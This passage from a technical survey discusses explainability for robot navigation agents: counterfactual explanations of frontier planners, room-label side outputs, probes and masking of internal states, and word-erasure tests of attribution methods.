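The robot enters the classroom, which turns out to be a dead end, and a supervisor asks why it did not follow the hallway. We can answer by replacing the classroom's 80% estimate with an unknown $p$ and keeping everything else the same. The expected costs become $56.5 - 31.5p$ for the classroom and $43.5 + p$ for the hallway. These are equal at $p = 0.4$, so the robot would have followed the hallway if its estimate for the classroom had been below 40%. This is a counterfactual explanation, which identifies a change that would have produced a different choice. It is more useful than saying that the classroom had the lower expected cost, because this robot always chooses the option with the lowest expected cost.

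By the same arithmetic, more confidence in the hallway would not have changed the choice. Even at 100%, the hallway's cost would be 40 m and the classroom's 31 m. Lowering the classroom's chance of success would flip the choice, but so would raising its cost of success from 20 m to just over 38 m. A system that gives counterfactual explanations therefore needs a way to select one change from many.

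### Generating an explanation

Stein selects the change by gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce some quantity. Here the quantity is the difference in expected cost between the person's preferred action $a_h$ and the robot's choice $a_t$:

$$\Delta Q = Q(b,a_h) - Q(b,a_t)$$

1. Compute $\Delta Q$. It starts above zero because the robot chose the cheaper option. In the classroom example it is 13 m.
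2. Rank the estimates by how much each contributes to lowering $\Delta Q$, and keep the most important few, usually four.
3. Adjust the network's weights using only the gradients from those estimates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until $\Delta Q$ falls below zero and the choice flips.
5. Insert the differences between the old and new estimates into template sentences.

Stein's blog post *explainable navigation under uncertainty* (2021) describes a robot in a maze where a green path on the floor marks the way to the goal. The robot headed for a different branch. According to the generated explanation, it would have preferred the correct branch if its estimate for the wrong one had been 36% instead of 98%, and its estimate for the correct one 94% instead of 86%. The explanation also listed two changes in cost, but both were 0.3 m or less, so a developer would look first at the 98% estimate.

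The list is incomplete, however. All the estimates come from one network, so adjusting its weights also shifts estimates that the explanation leaves out. Stein acknowledges this but argues that the explanation is still accurate, because adjusting the network until the listed estimates reach their new values does change the choice. But a reader would probably assume that the listed changes are enough on their own, as the drop to 40% was in the classroom example. A developer could check whether they are enough by changing only the listed estimates in the equation and comparing the two costs again.

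### Training by the same procedure

To train the network, Stein first had a planner with no learned parts make 1,000 trips in each of two simulated environments. At every step, the system recorded the robot's observations and the frontier that an oracle, a program with the complete map, would have chosen. For each recorded decision, training compares the oracle's choice with the best-scoring alternative and takes one gradient step that improves the score of the oracle's choice relative to that alternative. To generate an explanation, the system repeats such steps on a single decision until the choice flips.

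Stein argues that planning performance measures the quality of the explanations. If the updates contained too little information to correct bad choices, a network trained on them would plan badly.

The first environment was the maze with the green path, and the second was a set of university buildings generated from more than 100 real floor plans, with added clutter. Each planner made 1,000 trips in new maps from each environment. Two planners learned from the explanation-like updates, one using all the estimates at each step and the other using the four most important. A third learned only from auxiliary training signals, chiefly labels for whether each frontier led to the goal.

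| Planner | Average distance, maze | Average distance, university buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation-like updates, all estimates | 14.94 | 43.52 |
| Explanation-like updates, four estimates | 14.94 | 42.46 |
| Auxiliary signals only | 19.17 | 44.34 |
| No learning | 19.45 | 46.70 |

The large gain in the maze is weaker evidence than it looks. Stein notes that ordinary labels are enough for good performance there, and reduced their weight by a factor of 40 for all the learned planners so that the new procedure could make a difference. In the university buildings, the four-estimate planner travelled 9.1% less than the planner without learning, while the planner trained on auxiliary signals alone travelled 5.1% less. This modest advantage comes from a single training run of each planner. Limiting the updates to four estimates did not hurt performance, which is some evidence that short explanations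 can contain most of the useful information.

The estimates can be inaccurate even when the robot performs well, because training rewards any estimates that lead to the right choice. Stein warns that the network may "cheat" by giving artificially high chances of success so that the robot does not miss a route. A person who took a 98% in an explanation as the actual chance of success would then be misled, even though that number did determine the choice.

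Stein also used individual explanations to correct the robot. The test covered the 50 university trips on which the four-estimate planner did worst compared with the planner without learning. On each trip, the system intervened once, at the start of the longest stretch where the robot disagreed with the oracle. It generated an explanation in favour of the oracle's choice and kept the adjusted network for the rest of the trip.

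| Planner on the 50 selected trips | Average distance | Successful interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, no intervention | 124.24 | – |
| Learned, explanation with four estimates | 93.77 | 37 of 50 |
| Learned, explanation with all estimates | 92.81 | 43 of 50 |
| No learning | 85.05 | – |

One correction shortened these trips by about a quarter. The corrected robot still travelled further than the planner that used no learning, though Stein had picked the trips on which that planner had its biggest advantage. Some corrections failed because the gradients became too small to change the choice, or because the adjustment produced impossible values such as negative costs.

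These corrections changed the network's weights, so they also affected its estimates for frontiers the robot reached later. A supervisor who accepts an explanation listing four numbers therefore also accepts changes it doesn't list. In these experiments the oracle took the supervisor's place, and Stein left the question of how well people can use the explanations to future work.

### What the equation explains

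The planner calculates its choice of frontier from the map and the estimates. The camera images do not appear in the equation, so given the map, they can affect the choice only through the estimates. In the classroom example, changing 80% to 30% always redirects the robot. Explaining the choice by the estimates is therefore faithful, and anyone can check the explanation by recalculating. It goes one step further back in the decision process than the explanation in SemExp.

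But the equation does not explain why the network gave the classroom 80%. The width of the door, the lighting or a mark on the floor might have mattered. Stein describes the relationship between images and estimates as opaque, and suggests applying existing tools for inspecting image networks. An experimenter could test whether the floor mark mattered by recolouring it, keeping the rest of the image fixed, and comparing the change in the estimate with the change from recolouring something irrelevant. Under the equation, a fall from 80% to 60% would not change the robot's choice, but a fall to 35% would.

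There is already some evidence that colour affects the estimates. *Fast and Reliable Online Retraining and Adaptation for Robot Planning* (Stein, 2023) reports that a network trained in mazes where a green path marks the route makes errors in mazes where the path is grey.

Arnob and Stein (2023), in *Improving Reliable Navigation under Uncertainty via Predictions Informed by Non-Local Information*, designed maps in which only one cue could help the robot. The robot passes a red or blue area and later reaches a fork where that area is out of sight. The hallway of the same colour leads to the goal, and both the colour and the side vary at random. Arnob and Stein kept the planning equation but replaced the image network with one that passes information between places on the map. Over 100 trips, the robot travelled 204.85 grid cells on average, the same as a planner with the complete map. A version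 that used only local information to estimate each frontier averaged 323.46. Since no other cue could have led to the right hallway every time, the estimates must have depended on the colour the robot had seen earlier.

That inference requires artificial maps. Arnob and Stein's planner also beat the local version in university floor plans, averaging 40.80 m against 47.93 m, but real buildings contain many cues at once, so we can't tell from this result which ones the planner used.

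The equation also limits where the method works. It assumes that a region either leads to the goal or is a dead end, that exploring beyond a frontier reveals the whole region, and that the unseen space contains no loops. A ring-shaped corridor can break the last assumption because two frontiers can open onto the same unseen space. The calculation also keeps the estimates for other frontiers fixed after a hypothetical failure. In the classroom example, the hallway's estimate stayed at 90% after the classroom failed, though it should rise to 100% if the goal must be behind one of the two. Stein warns that both planning and explanations may be poor in buildings that break the model's assumptions. The simulated robot was also given its exact position and an accurate map of its surroundings, which real sensors do not guarantee.

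### Later planners with a similar rule

Stein's RAIL Group at George Mason University lists no newer paper under explainable planning, but its members have used the equation to answer other counterfactual questions. In *Data-Efficient Policy Selection for Navigation in Partial Maps via Subgoal-Based Abstraction*, Paudel and Stein (2023) ask how well a different network would have done on a trip the robot has already finished. Their system replays the recorded map and images with the other network's estimates and computes a lower bound on the distance the robot would have travelled. Replaying the original network reproduces the original trip exactly. This serves the same purpose as reinserting an agent's own output before testing an edited one. Paudel, Xiao and Stein (2024) extended the method to networks that continue to learn between trips in *Multi-Strategy Deployment-Time Learning and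 Adaptation for Navigation under Uncertainty*.

Other groups have built similar planners. In *GoalVLM* (2026), a vision-language model scores up to four frontiers, and a fixed rule weights that score at 65% and a score from the agent's map at 35%. *BeliefMapNav* (2025) orders frontiers by walking distance and the estimated chance of seeing the target from each. A developer could calculate flip points for both.

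Paudel, Khanal and colleagues (2026) replaced the trained network with a language model in *Object Search in Partially-Known Environments*. The robot knows where the furniture is but not what is in or on it. The language model estimates the chance that the target is at each location, and the robot uses a simpler version of the equation to choose where to look next. In 150 simulated homes, they compared this method with asking the language model to name the next location itself.

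| Method | Average travel cost, GPT-5 | Average travel cost, Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Equation, detailed prompt A | 242.38 | 224.70 |
| Equation, detailed prompt B | 252.14 | 215.59 |
| Equation, minimal prompt | 263.94 | 266.20 |
| Model chooses directly | 274.94 | 233.41 |

The equation gave better results in five of the six comparisons. In five searches by a real robot in an apartment, it reduced the average distance from 21.3 m to about 15 m. Making the choice open to recalculation therefore did not generally worsen performance. But the estimates are no easier to explain than before. Prompts A and B differ only in wording, yet the average costs differed by about 10 units with GPT-5 and 9 with Gemini. Some of that difference may be chance, but a supervisor who asked why the model gave a drawer 60% would have to consider the prompt's wording as a possible reason.

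## Next-room predictions

Stein's planner feeds its predictions about unseen space into a fixed equation, so changing a prediction can change the planner's choice. Other agents make predictions that are easier to read, such as labelling the space behind a doorway "kitchen". These can save time because, as *NaviScale* (2026) points out, an agent can see much of its current room by turning around, but has to find a doorway and walk through it to see another room. In some agents the label cannot affect the action, but an onlooker who sees "kitchen" appear on the map just before the agent walks there will probably still take the label as the reason.

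### Room labels in the Layout-aware Dreamer

*Layout-aware Dreamer for Embodied Referring Expression Grounding* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents an agent for REVERIE, a task whose instructions, such as "Go to the bedroom and clean the picture on the wall," describe only the destination and an object there.

The agent's map is a graph of positions, each with a panoramic photograph that the agent sees only on arrival. For a visited position, the agent stores a summary of the panorama and the objects in it. For an unvisited position, it stores an average of the partial views it has seen from other positions. At each step, the agent either stops or picks an unvisited position anywhere on the map, and a shortest-path algorithm takes it there.

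A network combines each position's summary with the rest of the map and the instruction. The result is a list of numbers $h_n$ for position $n$. To label the room, the agent compares $h_n$ with reference pictures. Li and colleagues had an image generator, GLIDE, draw a hundred pictures of each room type from prompts such as "A dining room with table and chairs", and kept a small, varied set for each type. The score for room type $i$ is

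$$c_{n,i} = \sum_{j=1}^{S} h_n \cdot e_{i,j}$$

where $e_{i,j}$ encodes the $j$-th of the $S$ pictures of that type. The type with the highest score becomes the label. During training, the network also receives the true type $i^*$ and a penalty:

$$L_{\text{room}} = -\log \frac{\exp(c_{n,i^*})}{\sum_i \exp(c_{n,i})}$$

The penalty is large when the true type gets a low probability. A fixed network encodes the pictures, so training can lower the penalty only by changing how the agent computes $h_n$.

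The agent also uses $h_n$ to choose its next position, but it does not use the scores or the label. Li and colleagues included the room prediction task so that $h_n$ would contain information about rooms, and they state that the task is "not used directly at inference time", meaning when the finished agent runs. Changing every "bedroom" to "garage", or deleting the reference pictures, would therefore not change the agent's path.

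Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude from one example that recognising the room type helped the agent track its progress. The agent is looking for a pillow in a bedroom. It labels its position "office" when it can see only chairs, "living room" once it has entered and seen a table and a television, and "bedroom" after another view. But the new views changed $h_n$, which determines both the label and the action, so the correct label and the successful route may have had the same cause.

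### The imagined destination

The same agent has another readable output that does reach the action. GLIDE draws five pictures of the destination from the instruction. The network compares every position on the map with these pictures and produces a second list of numbers, $\hat h_n$. It then combines the two lists:

$$\lambda_n = f_\lambda(h_n, \hat h_n)$$

$$s_n = (1-\lambda_n)\, f_1(h_n) + \lambda_n\, f_2(\hat h_n)$$

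Here $f_\lambda$, $f_1$ and $f_2$ are small trained networks, and $\lambda_n$ is the weight on the pictures. The agent adds $s_n$ to a score $b_n$ that does not depend on the pictures, and prefers the position with the highest total.

Suppose the agent is choosing between a hallway and a doorway, and $\lambda_n$ is 0.5 for both. All the numbers are invented.

| | Hallway | Doorway |
|---|---|---|
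| Score without pictures, $b_n$ | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Map score, $f_1(h_n)$ | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Picture score, $f_2(\hat h_n)$ | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Total | 4.5 | 4.75 |

The agent chooses the doorway. If different pictures lowered the doorway's picture score to 1.0 and changed nothing else, the doorway's total would fall to 3.75 and the agent would choose the hallway. If the picture score had a weight of 0.1, the agent would choose the hallway regardless of the pictures. The pictures are therefore one input among several.

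An experimenter could measure the pictures' influence by giving the agent pictures drawn for a different instruction while leaving its own instruction unchanged. New pictures drawn for the original instruction would serve as the control, as a paraphrase does for text. The pictures may help explain why the agent prefers one doorway to another. But they stay the same for the whole trip, so if the agent changes course halfway, the explanation must include something it has seen along the way.

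### What the ablations show

Li and colleagues tested the two components by ablation, comparing agents with and without them. They ran the agents in buildings that none had seen in training. Path-weighted success gives less credit for a successful trip if the agent took a detour.

| Agent | Trips that passed the target | Path-weighted success |
|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 58.68% | 34.45% |
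| Room prediction only | 63.90% | 37.66% |
| Imagined destination only | 61.03% | 37.41% |
| Both | 63.96% | 37.92% |

Room prediction alone raised path-weighted success by 3.2 points, and the imagined destination alone raised it by 3.0. Room prediction brought the slightly larger gain even though, unlike the imagined destination, it cannot influence the action. This is possible because the agents were trained differently. The comparison shows that learning to recognise rooms produced a better navigator, but not that any particular room guess caused a turn.

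How the agent learned about rooms also mattered. When Li and colleagues replaced the reference pictures with written descriptions of rooms, success fell from 57.00% to 51.38%. When they used an ordinary classifier instead, it fell to 53.73%. The agent that imagined only the destination, without predicting rooms, succeeded in 53.45% of trips. An onlooker would have seen the same kind of room label from all three versions that predicted rooms, but only training with pictures clearly improved success.

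### ORIST and other side outputs

Qi, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *The Road to Know-Where*, trained an agent called ORIST to make four predictions alongside its action. It predicts the direction of each position it could move to, the type of the next room, the type of the final room, and how much of the route it has completed. If $E$ stands for its encodings of the possible positions and $I$ for their average, the outputs are

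$$\text{action} = f_a(E), \qquad \text{directions} = f_d(E)$$

$$\text{next room} = f_n(I), \qquad \text{goal room} = f_g(I), \qquad \text{progress} = f_p(I)$$

Each $f$ is a separate small network, and none of the four predictions appears in the formula for the action. The predictions also can't affect later actions through memory, because ORIST's memory receives only $I$ and its own earlier contents. Qi and colleagues show one trip on which the predictions were correct and write that this information helped the agent decide. The equations support the narrower claim that training on the predictions may have improved $E$ and $I$.

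In their ablation, they added the training signals one at a time. They tested the agents on REVERIE and on NDH, a task in which the agent follows directions from a dialogue and earns credit for each metre of progress towards the goal.

| Training signals | NDH, new buildings | REVERIE, familiar buildings | REVERIE, new buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No direction or room signals | 2.86 m | 41.4% | 15.1% |
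| Direction | 3.09 m | 41.5% | 18.6% |
| Direction and next room | 3.15 m | 42.9% | 17.1% |
| Direction, next room and goal room | 3.30 m | 45.2% | 16.8% |

The room signals helped on NDH but lowered the success rate on REVERIE in new buildings from 18.6% to 16.8%. Qi and colleagues suggest that the next-room signal hurt performance because REVERIE's instructions do not mention a next room, and that its benefit in familiar buildings may come from overfitting. So whether training on rooms helps depends on the task and on how the agent learns about rooms.

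Developers still use this design, and some now remove the predictors before the agent runs. *StageVLN* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to predict how far it has turned and how much of the route it has completed, then discards both predictors. *FutureNav* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) adds three training tasks, including predicting numerical features of the next view. These tasks raised the success rate from 50.1% to 55.1%, although the finished agent normally chooses its actions with the predictors switched off. A prediction that the agent never computes cannot be the reason for its action, so this is an unusually clear case of a gain from training alone.

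In *Anticipate Before Acting* (2026), the network predicts a future view before it generates the action, and the action can use that prediction. Only an intervention could show how much the action depends on it. The prediction is a list of numbers, so a person could not read it.

### When a side output is still informative

A defender of room labels could reply that a label can be informative without causing the agent's action. A fuel gauge shows how much fuel is left, even though moving its needle by hand would not change how far the car can go. Similarly, the label and the action both come from the agent's internal state, which training has shaped to contain information about rooms. *Embodied Navigation with Auxiliary Task of Action Description Prediction* (2025) makes a related case for training an agent to describe its actions, partly because people can interpret the descriptions.

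The weakness in this reply is that the label and the action may depend on different parts of the state. Suppose, for simplicity, that the room score is $r \cdot h$ and the action score is $w \cdot h$, where $h$ is the state and $r$ and $w$ are lists of weights. Moving the state a small distance $\delta$ in the direction that favours "kitchen" gives

$$w \cdot (h + \delta r) - w \cdot h = \delta\,(w \cdot r)$$

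If $w \cdot r$ is large, a state that favours "kitchen" more strongly also shifts the action, so the label helps explain the action. If $w \cdot r$ is zero, the label can describe the state accurately but have no bearing on the action. Success rates can't distinguish these cases, so researchers have to study the internal state itself, for example with probes.

The Layout-aware Dreamer gives some reason to expect a link, because room training pulls the encoding of a bedroom towards pictures of bedrooms, and the agent then compares that encoding with pictures of its destination. However, the destination pictures added 3.0 points of path-weighted success without room training and only 0.3 with it, whereas they should have added more with it if room training helped in this way. The two components may have corrected the same mistakes, so this result does not rule out a link, but it does not support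 one.

Side outputs can still help developers. If an agent keeps labelling bedrooms "office", its state may not distinguish the two well, and developers can train it on more examples. They can also check whether trips fail more often when the labels are wrong. But an operator who corrects a label during a trip will not change where the agent goes.

### WIN's map of nearby rooms

*What Is Near?* (Gopinathan, Abu-Khalaf and colleagues, 2023) presents WIN, an agent built to follow step-by-step instructions. Correcting one of WIN's room predictions can redirect it. Gopinathan and colleagues first trained a separate network on the layouts of 900 scanned homes to predict the probable type of room in each cell of a small grid around the agent, including rooms behind walls. They then froze this network and trained the navigator with the grid as an input. One version of WIN multiplies the map prediction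 by the action probabilities.

The grid is one of the agent's inputs, along with the camera images and the instruction. Gopinathan and colleagues tested how much the grid matters by giving the agent different maps.

| Map | Success in new buildings | Path-weighted success |
|---|---|---|
| Random room types in random directions | 31.40% | 28.63% |
| True room types in random directions | 49.21% | 35.18% |
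| Predicted map | 72.29% | 64.37% |
| True map | 78.22% | 67.16% |

If all four rows come from the same trained agent, the comparison is an intervention on the predicted map, and the map clearly influences the agent. Gopinathan and colleagues do not say whether they retrained the agent for each map, but the low success with random maps suggests that they did not. An agent trained on random maps could have learned to ignore them, and should then have succeeded about as often as TD-STP, the agent that WIN extends, which succeeded in 70% of trips without a room map.

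The agent appears to use both what the rooms are and where they are. Of the two maps with random directions, it did 18 points better with the one that had the true room types, and correcting the directions as well added another 29 points. Part of the drop may still be a reaction to strange input, since a random map can put a garage in the middle of a bathroom.

The test measured whether the agent succeeded rather than which way it turned, so it does not show that the agent headed for where a false map put the rooms. Gopinathan and colleagues do report that the agent sometimes got stuck when the map favoured one direction and the images and instruction favoured the opposite one. To test whether the map explains individual turns, an experimenter could swap two rooms on the map at a single junction and record which way the agent goes.

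### Imagined rooms in a selection rule

SGImagineNav, a more recent object-finding agent, puts its room guesses into a rule that anyone can recalculate. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Imaginative World Modeling with Scene Graphs via VLM for Object Navigation*, give a vision-language model a top-down picture of the mapped area and ask it which rooms and objects probably lie beyond. The agent then scores each frontier $k$:

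$$\text{score}_k = \begin{cases} s_k & \text{if } s_k > \tau \\ g_k & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $s_k$ is the highest relevance to the target of any room or object near the frontier, whether seen or only predicted. $g_k$ measures how much unexplored space the agent could see on its way to the frontier, and $\tau$ is a fixed threshold. The agent picks the frontier with the highest score and uses a Fast Marching planner to reach it.

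In an invented example with $\tau = 0.6$, the agent is looking for a bed. It predicts a bedroom beyond frontier A, with a relevance of 0.8. Nothing relevant is near frontier B, which has an exploration score of 0.5, so the agent chooses A. If an operator changes "bedroom" to "garage", which has a relevance of 0.1, and A's exploration score is 0.3, the agent chooses B instead. But if the agent had already seen a bedside table with a relevance of 0.7 near A, it would still choose A. The predicted room therefore explains the choice only in some cases, which can be identified from the formula.

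The agent needs no training for navigation, so Hu and colleagues could switch prediction on and off without retraining. In 400 simulated searches, success rose from 57.25% without prediction to 62.50% with it, a gain of 21 searches. The predictions must have changed the agent's behaviour while it was running, so this comparison avoids the main weakness of the Layout-aware Dreamer's ablation. The gain is still a net figure, like SemExp's gains from true labels.

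As in Stein's planner, the formula does not explain the prediction itself. The prompt calls for up to 20 words of reasoning for each predicted room, but the reasoning comes after the room label, and the scoring rule does not use it.

A prediction can affect the action without being accurate. In a repeatability test of SGImagineNav's completed maps, only about 18% of the top guesses were correct. *MAPLE* (Aladum and Ahmed, 2026) found that more accurate map predictions did not necessarily lead to better exploration in a different system.

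### Instructions that name a room

The room information in an agent's instruction may also have less influence than it seems to. Yang, Majumdar and Lee (2023), in *Behavioral Analysis of Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents*, studied HAMT, a different agent from those above, and changed its instruction rather than a room prediction. They cut recorded routes and their instructions short, then added a sentence such as "Walk towards the bathroom" to each instruction. They led the agent along the shortened route and recorded the probability it gave to each possible next position, with and without the added sentence.

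In 8,614 cases, a room of the named type was one step away and probably visible. Yang and colleagues measured how much closer the agent's next move would bring it to the room, weighting each possible move by its probability. The average was −0.41 without the added sentence and −0.15 with it, presumably in metres. The agent therefore tended to move away from the room in both conditions, but the sentence weakened that tendency.

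HAMT responded much more strongly to other instructions. Telling it to turn left and walk forward raised the probability of going left by 38 percentage points. On average, it gave 44% of its probability to correct positions after instructions to turn, but only 27% after instructions to walk towards a room.

Yang and colleagues also added a sentence naming a room several steps away and let the agent move until it stopped. The sentence had little or no effect, and they conclude that HAMT cannot search for a room it does not see. HAMT learned from step-by-step directions, so it had rarely needed to search for a room by name. The Layout-aware Dreamer learned from instructions that name only the destination, so it may respond more strongly to a named room.

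Repeating the test on the Layout-aware Dreamer would need an extra control, because changing "bedroom" to "kitchen" in its instruction would also change the pictures that GLIDE generates of the destination. To find out whether the word or the pictures redirect the agent, an experimenter would have to change each one while holding the other fixed.

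## Reading the network's internal state instead of its outputs

Researchers can examine an agent's internal state to find out whether a side output, such as the Layout-aware Dreamer's room label, affects the action. For example, they can train a probe, a small model that predicts a fact about the scene from the network's internal numbers. If the probe works in rooms it was not trained on, the state contains information about that fact. Researchers still need an intervention to show that the agent uses the information.

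### What iSEE's probes could read

In *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) built a system called iSEE and applied it to agents in simulated rooms. Some agents had to find a named kind of object, while others had to reach a point using a sensor that gave its distance and direction at every step. Each agent had a memory of 512 numbers, called units, which it updated from its latest inputs. A final layer computed the action from those units alone, so the memory was a bottleneck, but people could not read its contents directly.

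A capable agent rarely collides with furniture or retraces its steps, so its own trips would include few examples of either. Dwivedi and colleagues therefore forced the agents along routes steered by a person who did both on purpose. They trained the probes on about 28,000 recorded steps and tested them on about 20,000 from other rooms. As a control, they probed networks of the same design that had no navigation training.

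For the better object-finding agent, which succeeded in 45.8% of searches, the probe could partly predict whether the spot directly ahead was reachable, with a correlation of 0.45. Given one reachable and one blocked spot, the probe would rank the reachable one higher about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions were worse for spots behind the agent. Probes on this agent also did better than probes on the untrained networks at predicting the target's visibility, distance and direction, and whether the agent had visited a place before. They predicted collisions poorly.

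The results for the point-reaching agents show how a probe can mislead. Probes could predict reachability even from untrained networks, apparently because of the distance sensor. If the distance to the goal has just changed, the agent must have moved, so the place behind it is probably free. A probe can learn this inference even if the agent never makes it. The trained agents' units also predicted progress, measured as distance from the starting point. But the units that contributed most to this prediction hardly varied during a trip, and Dwivedi and colleagues suspect that the probe combined them with units that track the distance to the target.

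*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) examined an agent's memory by giving it to a second agent instead of using a probe. The first agent had no camera and navigated by sensing its own motion. The second agent travelled between the same two points far better with this memory than without it. The memory therefore held information that could guide navigation, although the second agent may have used it differently from the first.

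### Masking individual units

Dwivedi and colleagues next ranked the units by how much each contributed to a probe's prediction and masked the top ones by fixing each at its average value. They then let the agents navigate and compared the results with those from masking random units.

For the object-finding agent, masking 10 units linked to target visibility lowered path-weighted success more than masking 50 random units. Masking the units that best predicted reachability also made its routes less efficient, but it raised the share of searches that succeeded, perhaps because the agent explored more. Masking 50 such units in the point-reaching agent had almost no effect, even though reachability could be read from both kinds of agent.

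Masking 50 progress units brought the point-reaching agent's success rate close to zero. Six of those units were also among the 50 that best predicted distance to the target, and masking only these six caused a drastic drop in success. The agent therefore probably failed because it lost track of the target rather than of how far it had come, which would make "progress" the wrong name for what the masking removed.

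Masking also puts the network into unusual states. Suppose one unit is 1 when the target is on the left and 0 when it is on the right, and another unit does the reverse. If the target is equally often on either side, each unit averages 0.5, so masking both sets them to 0.5 at the same time. This never happens on a normal trip, and the agent may go wrong because it never learned to handle that combination. Masking random units is a partial control, since it creates unusual states too. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes a way to reduce the problem by moving a network's state only along the curved surface where its usual states lie.

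Masking can also understate the importance of a fact, because the network may store it in several places. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) found such redundancy in models that control robot arms. The researchers split the models' internal states into features linked to concepts such as objects and motions. Removing a single feature changed nothing in 28% to 92% of concept-task combinations.

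The named facts also don't account for everything the agent needs. When Dwivedi and colleagues masked half of the units that were irrelevant to predicting any of these facts, the point-reaching agent's success rate fell from 87.9% to 57.8%. Those units presumably held useful information that the researchers had not probed for.

### Readable information that does not control the action

The clearest cases of a model encoding a fact without acting on it come from robot arms. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept a scene fixed and changed the instruction to name a different visible object. Across four models in simulation, the arm went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the newly named one in 0.5% to 13.0%. But probes on two of the models identified the new object almost perfectly.

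That accuracy is not very surprising, because the probes read the part of the network that processes the instruction, which had just received the object's name. But it does rule out the explanation that the models had lost the name by that point. The models also responded to language. Replacing the whole instruction with a random sentence lowered the success rate of one model, π0.5, from 98.2% to 64.9% on the same set of tasks. In many robot datasets, each scene always comes with the same task, so a model can learn to choose the object based on the scene rather than the instruction.

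An experimenter can also insert an internal state recorded during another run. Grant and colleagues recorded π0.5's internal state during one task and wrote it into the movement-generating part of the network during another. In 1,968 simulated episodes, the arm followed the recorded task's path 99.6% of the time. On a physical arm, the recorded task replaced the instructed one in 26 of 26 trials in one direction of transfer and 18 of 26 in the other. Random changes of the same size had this effect in 1 of 48 trials.

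Grant and colleagues then moved the recorded task's object by 10 to 15 cm. The arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials with the old state inserted, and to the object itself without it. The inserted state therefore specified a location, so "reaching for the toy" would be a poor description of it. But they overwrote the state at every step and late in the computation, which comes close to replaying the movement, so the result is better evidence of how the model carries out a movement than of how it picks its target.

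Makowski and colleagues tried smaller changes inside DualVLN, the indoor route-following agent. They found neurons associated with words such as "left" and "forward" and held their activity at set values. Favouring "left" over "right" increased left moves by 7.8% and reduced right moves by 3.0%. Favouring "forward" over "turn" reduced left moves by 19.3% but right moves by only 0.8%. The effects were in the expected directions, but they come from only five episodes.

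Their experiment on AwareVLN, which sometimes writes reasoning before it acts, had a better control. With a fisheye camera, AwareVLN wrote reasoning at only 3% of decisions. Adding a direction computed from earlier examples of reasoning raised this to as much as 100%, while adding random directions left it at 3% or less. On a real robot, the success rate rose from 37.2% to 74.4%. However, an operator applied the change only after the unmodified agent had failed, so the higher figure includes a second chance. Without a comparison that also gives the unmodified agent a second chance, we can't tell how much the added reasoning helped.

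### Erasing words along a forced path

Another approach is to test whether an explanation identifies the inputs that matter. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) did this in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Vision-and-Language Navigation* for two indoor agents that follow written route instructions, Rec-VLN-BERT and EnvDrop. The explanations were scores for how much each word in the instruction contributed to a given move.

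Erasing the highest-scoring words just before a move can fail as a test of the scores, because the agent may already have stored the information. If the instruction begins "Go to the living room", for example, erasing "living" at the second step may do nothing. If the word is erased at the start instead, the agent may take another route and see different things. Chen and colleagues solved both problems.

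1. Run the agent with the full instruction and record its moves.
2. Choose a move and compute each word's importance for it.
3. Return to the start and erase the most important words.
4. Force the agent to repeat its recorded moves up to the chosen one, so that it sees the same views while its memory builds up from the shortened instruction.
5. Let it choose the next move and compare that with the original choice.

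A reverse test kept only the words scored as important and erased the rest. If the scores are faithful, erasing the important words should often change the agent's move, and keeping only those words should rarely change it.

One set of scores came from attention, the weights a network uses when it combines information from different words. Others came from gradients, which measure how much the probability of the chosen move responds to a tiny change in a word's numerical representation. Integrated gradients add up this response over a gradual change from a blank instruction to the real one:

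$$\text{score}_i = (e_i - e_i^0)\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial p\bigl(e^0 + \alpha(e - e^0)\bigr)}{\partial e_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $e_i$ represents word $i$, $e_i^0$ is its blank replacement, $p$ is the probability of the chosen move, and $\alpha$ runs from the blank instruction to the full one. The summing helps when the agent is nearly certain of its move, because a tiny change to an essential word may barely affect $p$ even though removing the word would change the move.

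The table shows how often the agent's move changed on Room-to-Room routes in new buildings. Chen and colleagues erased or kept four words from instructions that averaged 30 words.

| Source of word scores | Rec-VLN-BERT, words erased | Rec-VLN-BERT, only those words kept | EnvDrop, words erased | EnvDrop, only those words kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 28.7% | 47.0% | 21.3% | 49.8% |
| Gradient × input | 35.4% | 42.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% |
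| Integrated gradients | 48.1% | 31.1% | 49.4% | 35.8% |

Integrated gradients did best for Rec-VLN-BERT by a wide margin. For EnvDrop, multiplying the gradient by the word's representation worked about as well as integrated gradients. Attention did poorly for both, so a display that highlights the words with the most attention would often highlight the wrong ones.

Chen and colleagues also tested words that people had marked as the reasons for each move. When the agent was on the reference route, erasing these words changed 36.7% of Rec-VLN-BERT's moves and 28.3% of EnvDrop's. Erasing the same number of words chosen by integrated gradients changed 49.1% and 50.2%, respectively. The words people marked were plausible reasons, but less faithful to what these agents used than the words chosen by integrated gradients.

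The results have no baseline for randomly chosen words, so they are better evidence of how the methods rank than of how good any of them is. Unusual inputs are a problem here too, especially when only four words of an instruction remain. To limit this, Chen and colleagues averaged two forms of erasure, cutting the words out and replacing them with blanks. Forcing the agent along the path may add to the problem, since an agent with a shortened instruction might never have taken that route by itself.

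### Blurring parts of the image

The Interventional Significance Score applies a similar idea to images. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, developed it for π0.5 on robot-arm tasks. They blur a random set of image patches, run the model again and measure how far its action moves. After $N$ rounds, usually 100, the score for patch $i$ is

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N(1-p)}\sum_{k=1}^{N}(1-m_{k,i})\,\lVert a_k-a\rVert^2$$

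where $a$ is the original action, $a_k$ is the action in round $k$, $p$ is the chance that a patch stays sharp, and $m_{k,i}$ is 0 if patch $i$ was blurred and 1 if it was not. The score is roughly the average change in the action over the rounds in which that patch was blurred. A patch of bare wall still gets some credit when a blurred cup in the same round changes the action, so the differences between patches matter more than the scores themselves.

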